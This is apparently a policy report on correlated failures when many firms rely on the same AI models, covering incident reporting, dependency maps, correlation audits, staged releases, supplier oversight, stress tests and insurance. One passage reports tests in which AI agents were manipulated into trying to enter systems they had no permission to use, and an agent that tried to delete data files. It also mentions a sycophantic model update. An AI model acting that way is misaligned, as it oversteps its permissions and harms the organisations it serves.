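Before a firm uses a trading model, its validation team usually tests it on past market data. These tests can reveal programming errors, excessive orders and losses the model would have made in earlier crises. Such testing, a check of the installed software and enforced limits could together have prevented Knight's loss.

Past data are much less useful for predicting feedback. Recorded prices include the reactions of whoever was trading then, and they do not change in response to a new model's orders. They also can't show how competitors' current systems would react. A model can therefore do well when tested on ten years of data and still contribute to a crash when many firms use similar models.

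A validation team can partly address this by running many copies of its model in a simulated market and giving them all the same false news. Repeating the runs would also help, since identical language models can act differently. The test shows what would happen if many competitors used a similar model, but the firm still wouldn't know how many do.

Human traders can see when prices are moving unusually fast or buyers are disappearing, and they can switch off their own systems if they have time. Knight's staff had 45 minutes and still made the problem worse. In the flash crash, high-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds.

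Even with more time, a trader often can't tell whether a price is falling because of bad news or because similar systems are reacting to each other. The safest response for one firm may be to stop buying, and if many firms do this, the price falls further.

An exchange sees much more because it receives every firm's orders. It can detect a sudden fall and pause trading for everyone, but it normally can't tell from an order whether a language model influenced the decision, or which model.

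## Which controls can act across many organisations?

A system-level control is a safeguard that can monitor or stop many organisations' AI systems at once. Outside stock exchanges, hardly anyone can monitor systems this widely, and even fewer can stop them. Several system-level controls exist, but lawmakers designed most of the binding ones for cloud outages and cyberattacks.

| Control | Who runs it | Information it needs | What it can do | Status in December 2026 |
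|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled incident reports | Regulators, public databases | Reports that name the model and version | Reveal a shared fault | Partly in force |
| Dependency maps | Regulators, deployers | Direct and indirect suppliers | Show who is exposed | Partly in force in EU finance |
| Correlation audits | Researchers | Many models' answers to the same prompts | Show which models err together | Tested in research |
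| Gradual release and rollback | Model providers | Results from the old and new versions | Limit and reverse a faulty update | Mostly voluntary |
| Independent fallbacks | Deployers | The backup's own suppliers | Keep work going | Recommended in finance |
| Limits on unapproved actions | Deployers, payment networks | What each system may do | Cap the damage | Mostly voluntary |
| Critical-supplier rules | Financial regulators | Suppliers' records, inspections | Make suppliers more resilient | In force, but not for specialist AI developers |
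| Stress tests | Regulators | Every firm's emergency plan | Reveal plans that clash | Proposed for AI |
| Insurance | Insurers | Clients' shared suppliers | Pay for losses, reward variety | In use, with exclusions |
| Diversity and randomness | Deployers | How far errors overlap | Make shared errors rarer | Tested in research |

### Incident reports

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The duty covers only high-risk systems, so it can have little effect until the postponed rules for those systems start to apply in December 2027. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the European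 Commission's AI Office.

Neither duty would necessarily lead to a report about the weekly-paid workers, because no single refusal looks like a serious incident and discrimination law does not normally protect people on the basis of how often they are paid. Thirty lenders could wrongly refuse 18,000 people in a month without any lender having to report it. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database accept less serious cases, but they rely heavily on news coverage, which rarely includes individual loan refusals.

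Finance has a more developed system. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial institutions to report major technology incidents. Outside suppliers caused a third of the failures in the regulators' first annual report, according to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026). No bank could have worked that out from its own log. But the figure covers only failures that somebody noticed and classified as major, so it may leave out a model that stays online while misreading bank statements.

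Pooling reports can also take weeks. Suppose each of the 30 lenders has a 5% chance per week of discovering the fault, and half of those that discover it report it. A regulator needs at least two reports to see that the problem is shared. The chance of getting at least two in the first week is about 17%, and it takes four weeks to reach 80%.

Someone still has to recognise that reports from different organisations describe the same failure. One lender may report a fall in approvals and another a run of complaints from nurses. Requiring each report to name the model, its version and the date of its last update would probably help more than requiring a longer description of the harm.

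### Maps of who depends on what

A dependency map records which deployments use which models, data suppliers and cloud services. It cannot detect a fault, but after a few reports it can show what the affected deployments have in common, which is evidence about the cause.

Suppose 30 of a country's 300 lenders use a newly updated model. Five lenders report a jump in refusals, and the map shows that all five use that model. If the reports had nothing to do with the model, the chance that all five lenders would use it is less than one in 100,000. But if 240 of the 300 lenders used the model, the chance would be about one in three. The map is therefore least informative about the most popular models, which can do the most damage. A record of when each lender installed the update would help, because lenders that had not yet installed it would serve as a comparison group.

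The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial institutions to keep a register of their technology contracts, and EU regulators have used these registers to decide which suppliers are critical. The registers are the closest thing in force to a map of which organisations depend on which AI models. But a bank often contracts with a software company that uses another company's model, and the bank may not know when the software company changes models.

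In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, reported that dependence on suppliers and correlation between markets are particularly hard to monitor. It blamed limited data, a lack of transparency and how quickly AI systems change. A year later the European Central Bank was still advising institutions to map their AI and cloud suppliers and to plan fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. The law firm Skadden also recommends a central inventory of AI systems in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). An inventory at each bank is a good start, but someone still has to combine them.

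### Auditing models for shared errors

A map of suppliers also doesn't show correlation risk, since two unrelated companies can build models that make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou offer a way to look for this risk without access to the models' code or training data. In their study of 38 models, similarly structured writing was associated with shared errors.

Their method relies on file compression. A compressor shortens text by exploiting patterns, so two texts with similar patterns compress well together. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

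NCD = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 600 together, the distance is (600 − 400)/500 = 0.4. If they shared no patterns, they would take about 900 bytes together and the distance would be about 1.

Tieman and Markou collected repeated answers from each model to 100 open-ended prompts and calculated the average distance between the answers for each of the 703 pairs of models. Length and the mix of characters also affect this distance, so they shuffled the bytes of every answer 20 times, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distances that the shuffled text could explain. The remaining distance reflects how the models order and structure their answers.

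They tested whether this predicted shared failure by giving the models ten unrelated sets of questions. Pairs of models that differed more in structure gave the same wrong answer less often, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and differences in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten tests but clear on only four individually. It weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13 with better measures of meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once structure was held fixed, so a deployer that picks a second model because its answers seem to say different things may gain little independence.

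The researchers also examined all 501,942 possible groups of five models. They selected the 200 most diverse for each test and compared them with other groups of similar accuracy. When at least three of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 correct answers per 100 questions, while the comparison groups gave 12.7 and 71.6. When four had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions, and their answers were no more reliable.

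Removing one wrong answer in ten is worthwhile if an organisation is already paying for five models, but most of the wrong answers remain. A more direct test gave weaker evidence. When all five models were wrong, those in diverse groups seemed to give the same wrong answer less often, but the result was compatible with no difference. Tieman and Markou did not test AI agents, and their question sets are very different from loan applications.

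For now, the audit is most useful as a screening tool. A regulator or insurer could run it on the models its banks use and investigate any pair that looks unusually similar. It needs only the models' outputs, so providers would not have to cooperate. The AI Act does not require this screening.

### Gradual release and rollback

A provider can limit the spread of a faulty update by releasing each update to a small share of users first. Software companies call this a canary release. If the new version does worse than the old one, the provider can withdraw it before most users receive it.

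The 30 lenders together process 12,000 applications a day. Suppose the provider sends a random 5% of them, or 600, to the updated model. The old version classifies 50% of applicants as having steady income, and the new one 40%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5/11,400 + 0.4 × 0.6/600) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

so a gap of ten points would stand out on the first day. By then the lenders would have wrongly refused about 30 people instead of 600. Christmas or a recession could not explain the gap, because both versions received applications on the same day.

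Releasing an update to a small group first works only if somebody measures the right thing. The provider may not know that whether a person gets a loan depends on the word "steady", and privacy rules may stop its engineers from looking. OpenAI tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small group first, and those users liked it.

How a provider chooses the 5% also affects who can detect the fault. If it picks individual requests, each lender wrongly refuses about one extra person a day. No lender is likely to notice that, so detection depends on the provider. If it picks one or two whole lenders, their own drift monitors are much more likely to detect the fault, but their applicants suffer its full effect.

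Some providers let deployers stay on a specific dated version of a model, so a cautious lender can wait while others try the update. This gives the same protection as a gradual release, but it also delays any improvements, which would be a serious problem if the update closed a security hole.

Providers mostly decide for themselves how to release updates. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, called on governments to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment" as a priority (Financial Stability Board, 2026). Bengio and colleagues found earlier in the year that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to turn some practices into law.

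### Fallbacks and limits on action

A fallback is whatever a deployer uses when its main system fails, such as a second model, an older scoring formula or a team of loan officers. It protects against a shared fault only if it doesn't depend on the same model or cloud service as the main system and still works when other deployers need their fallbacks too.

Deployers rarely test the second condition, because they cannot do it alone. Suppose three providers have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, and the largest one fails. If all its customers switch to the second provider, that provider's load rises from 30% to 80% of the market, about 2.7 times its normal level. Even if the customers split between the other two providers in proportion to size, each provider has to handle twice its usual traffic. A lender that tested its own switch on a normal day would have found that it worked, because the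 failed provider's other customers would not have been switching at the same time.

Limits on what an AI system may do without approval reduce the damage from faults nobody has predicted. The FSB's final report on AI practices, published in October 2026, describes tests at a large life insurance company in which AI agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that one agent tried to delete data files. An agent without access to the files cannot delete them, whatever instructions it receives.

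Spending limits at individual companies add up. If 1,000 companies each let a purchasing agent spend $5,000 a day without approval, a shared fault could waste $5 million a day while every company stayed within its limit. Only a payment network, or a provider with a view of all the agents, could enforce a limit on the total. Stock exchanges use trading halts in a similar way.

### Rules for critical suppliers

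Financial regulators have direct power over some companies that many banks depend on. Under DORA, EU authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical if it is important to the whole financial system and difficult to replace. A lead overseer can then demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. The supplier may also face financial penalties in some circumstances.

The authorities designated 19 suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future and that some had shown interest in joining the system. They gave no timetable.

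The UK has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The first four designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes them as part of a rolling programme, with more expected. In January a UK parliamentary committee had called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*), and the July list covered the cloud providers.

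The regulators therefore supervise some of the companies through which banks buy AI. A bank that uses Claude on Amazon's platform has a supervised supplier, but Anthropic, which trains and updates the model, is outside both regimes. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that the EU's control over cloud providers could also be limited, even though it has designated some of their European subsidiaries.

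Designating the AI developers would close the most obvious gap, but it might not help with wrong answers. The rules mainly concern resilience, meaning whether a service stays available and secure and recovers quickly after a failure. Claude mostly stayed online during Anthropic's six weeks of bugs. An overseer with the power to demand records could ask how a provider tests its updates, which would matter more to the weekly-paid workers than how fast its servers restart. Both regimes also cover only finance, so neither would apply to a hospital's sepsis model or an employer's screening software.

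### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The FSB covers more countries but cannot force anyone to follow its advice. It published a consultation on AI practices on 10 June 2026, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), and the final version on 15 October. The 12 practices include testing, human oversight and managing dependence on outside AI providers, with attention to concentration and business continuity. They are voluntary, but Skadden expects them to influence supervisors.

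Nearly all of the advice is about what one institution should do. Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, made this point in its *Response to Consultation*, which called the FSB's list of risks "comprehensive at the level of the individual institution". A bank that followed all 12 practices would know a good deal about its own suppliers but very little about whether its competitors had made the same choices.

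Bailey's letter to the G20 finance ministers in August 2026 went further, asking institutions and their suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", according to CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets*. It also asked them to be able to rebuild critical systems from bare machines after an attack. His main concern was that advanced AI would make cyberattacks faster and cheaper, so the letter is stronger evidence that regulators worry about simultaneous failure than that they have a plan for models whose errors go unnoticed.

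### Stress tests and insurance

In a stress test, a regulator gives many firms the same hypothetical crisis and adds up their responses. DORA already requires financial institutions to test their own resilience, and the UK committee that asked for AI providers to be designated also wanted AI-specific stress tests.

A useful test would include at least two scenarios. In the first, a popular model becomes unavailable for a week. Each lender names its fallback, and the regulator might find that 20 of the 30 have chosen the same rival model. In the second, the model stays online but misjudges a tenth of applicants, and the regulator measures how long each lender takes to notice. The second would be harder to run, because a lender that knows about the test will look for the fault. The regulator could avoid this by planting altered outputs in past files, as organisations can do to test their own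 reviewers.

Insurers have a financial reason to find shared weaknesses. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, its payouts will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If every client uses the same model and only a fault in that model can cause a claim, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining one. An insurer that held only enough money to cover independent claims would go bankrupt in that year.

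An insurer can respond by limiting its total payout for one event, charging more to clients that share a supplier, or refusing to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Exclusions protect the insurer, but they leave deployers without cover for losses they may be least able to predict. A discount for deployers with an independent fallback would do more to reduce the risk, but the insurer would first need a reliable way to check that independence.

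### The cost of being different

Using several models makes identical failures less likely, provided the models really differ. Switching providers does not guarantee a real difference. The models Tieman and Markou studied came from 20 providers, yet their answers varied little in meaning and structure, perhaps because the providers use similar data and methods.

Diversity can also reduce accuracy. In the programming tests by Nogueira and colleagues, the strongest model alone slightly outperformed the best pair. Tieman and Markou avoided that loss by comparing groups of similar accuracy, but a deployer that followed their approach would have to run five models to get about one more correct answer per 100 questions.

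Adding randomness is a cheaper way to vary decisions. In the earlier example, four employers share an algorithm that rejects the same 400 of 1,000 applicants. If each employer sent a random 10% of its rejected applicants to a recruiter anyway, each recruiter would read 640 applications instead of 600. The chance that all four employers still screen out a given person would fall to 0.9⁴, or 66%, so about 138 of the 400 would reach at least one recruiter. If the algorithm was wrong about 40 of the 400, about 14 of them would get another chance. Most of the extra reading would be wasted, because the algorithm was right about the other 360.

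When one organisation uses a different model from the others, the benefit often goes to somebody else. Suppose 30 lenders use the same model, everyone applies to three of them at random, and a fault makes the model wrongly refuse 10,000 people. None of the 10,000 gets a loan. If one lender had used a different model without the fault, a tenth of them, or about 1,000 people, would have applied there and got a loan.

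Suppose the lender earns $50 on each of those loans, and each borrower gains $300 from having one. The different model is less accurate in normal times, which costs the lender $100,000 between one such fault and the next. Switching would gain the lender $50,000 but cost it $100,000, so it keeps the popular model. The switch would have left the lender and borrowers $250,000 better off in total, because the borrowers would have gained $300,000.

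The lender would switch if it earned more than $100 on each loan, so competition sometimes produces diversity without regulation. The incentive is greatest when all other lenders use the same model, because a lender with a different one gets all the customers its rivals wrongly refuse. But a lender has to expect the fault before it can plan to profit from it. Its managers may also prefer to use the same model as their competitors, since a shared failure is easier to explain.

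An October 2025 workshop run by OSFI, the Canadian banking supervisor, suggests that people in the field would rather place most of the work of managing supplier risks on suppliers or a shared body. When asked which measures would most strengthen resilience against these risks, 52% of participants chose legislation for AI service providers and 44% chose common testing and certification. Only 27% chose moving models to alternative suppliers, and 4% chose mandatory incident reporting. Participants could pick up to two options, so a low score does not mean they opposed the measure.

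### When one correction for everyone is worth the risk

When organisations share a model and its provider corrects a fault, they can all get the correction at once. If they use 30 separate models, each can have a different fault that a different team has to find. This is a large advantage of sharing a model, and arguments for diversity tend to leave it out.

Suppose a model has faults equally often whether one lender uses it or all 30 do. At the earlier 5% chance per week, a lender working alone takes 20 weeks on average to find a fault. If correcting it takes another week, the fault does harm for 147 days on average. When all 30 lenders share the model, the first lender to find the fault does so after about nine days on average. If that lender tells the provider immediately and the provider also takes a week to correct it, the fault does harm for about 16 days.

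If a wrong refusal did the same harm in both cases, the shared model would be better by a factor of nine. But a refusal is worse when other lenders refuse the same person. Let m be the harm from each error under a shared model, divided by the harm from each error when the models are separate. The shared model does less damage overall if

m × (time to detect + time to correct, shared) < time to detect + time to correct, separate

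The speed of the response therefore determines how much extra damage a shared model can do before it becomes the worse choice.

| How the shared fault ends | Days to detect and correct | Highest m at which sharing still does less damage |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as the GPT-4o update | 5 | 29 |
| The first lender to find it tells the provider | 16 | 9 |
| As slowly as Anthropic's three bugs | 43 | 3.4 |
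| Every lender finds it alone and tells nobody | 147 | 1 |

To calculate an example value of m, suppose an applicant tries two lenders. One wrong refusal does 1 unit of harm, through the delay and the trouble of applying again, and being refused by both adds another 20. With separate models, two faults will rarely affect the same person at the same time, so a typical wrong refusal does 1 unit of harm. With a shared model, the same fault makes both lenders refuse, and the total harm is 1 + 1 + 20 = 22, or 11 per refusal, so m is 11. At that value, the shared model is better only if somebody detects and corrects the fault within about 13 days.

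The 16 days in the table just miss that limit. Cutting the correction time from a week to three days would meet it, as would a gradual release that exposed the fault on its first day. If the lenders keep their discoveries to themselves, sharing a model has no advantage to offset the extra harm. Incident reporting and diversity are therefore partly substitutes, since lenders that share their discoveries faster have less need to use different models.

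These numbers are invented, and some of the assumptions could easily be wrong. If more users and better testing halved the number of faults in the shared model, every limit in the last column would double. But m could be far higher than 11 in a financial market, where simultaneous errors amplify each other, or where the harm is irreversible. Quick correction also doesn't help with faults that no lender recognises.

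Some faults also take a long time to fix. A provider can reverse an update in a day, but a flaw from the training data may be in every earlier version too, and removing it could take months. Deployers then have to install the correction, which can also be slow. Some healthcare organisations kept using Epic's original sepsis model for years after a better version came out.
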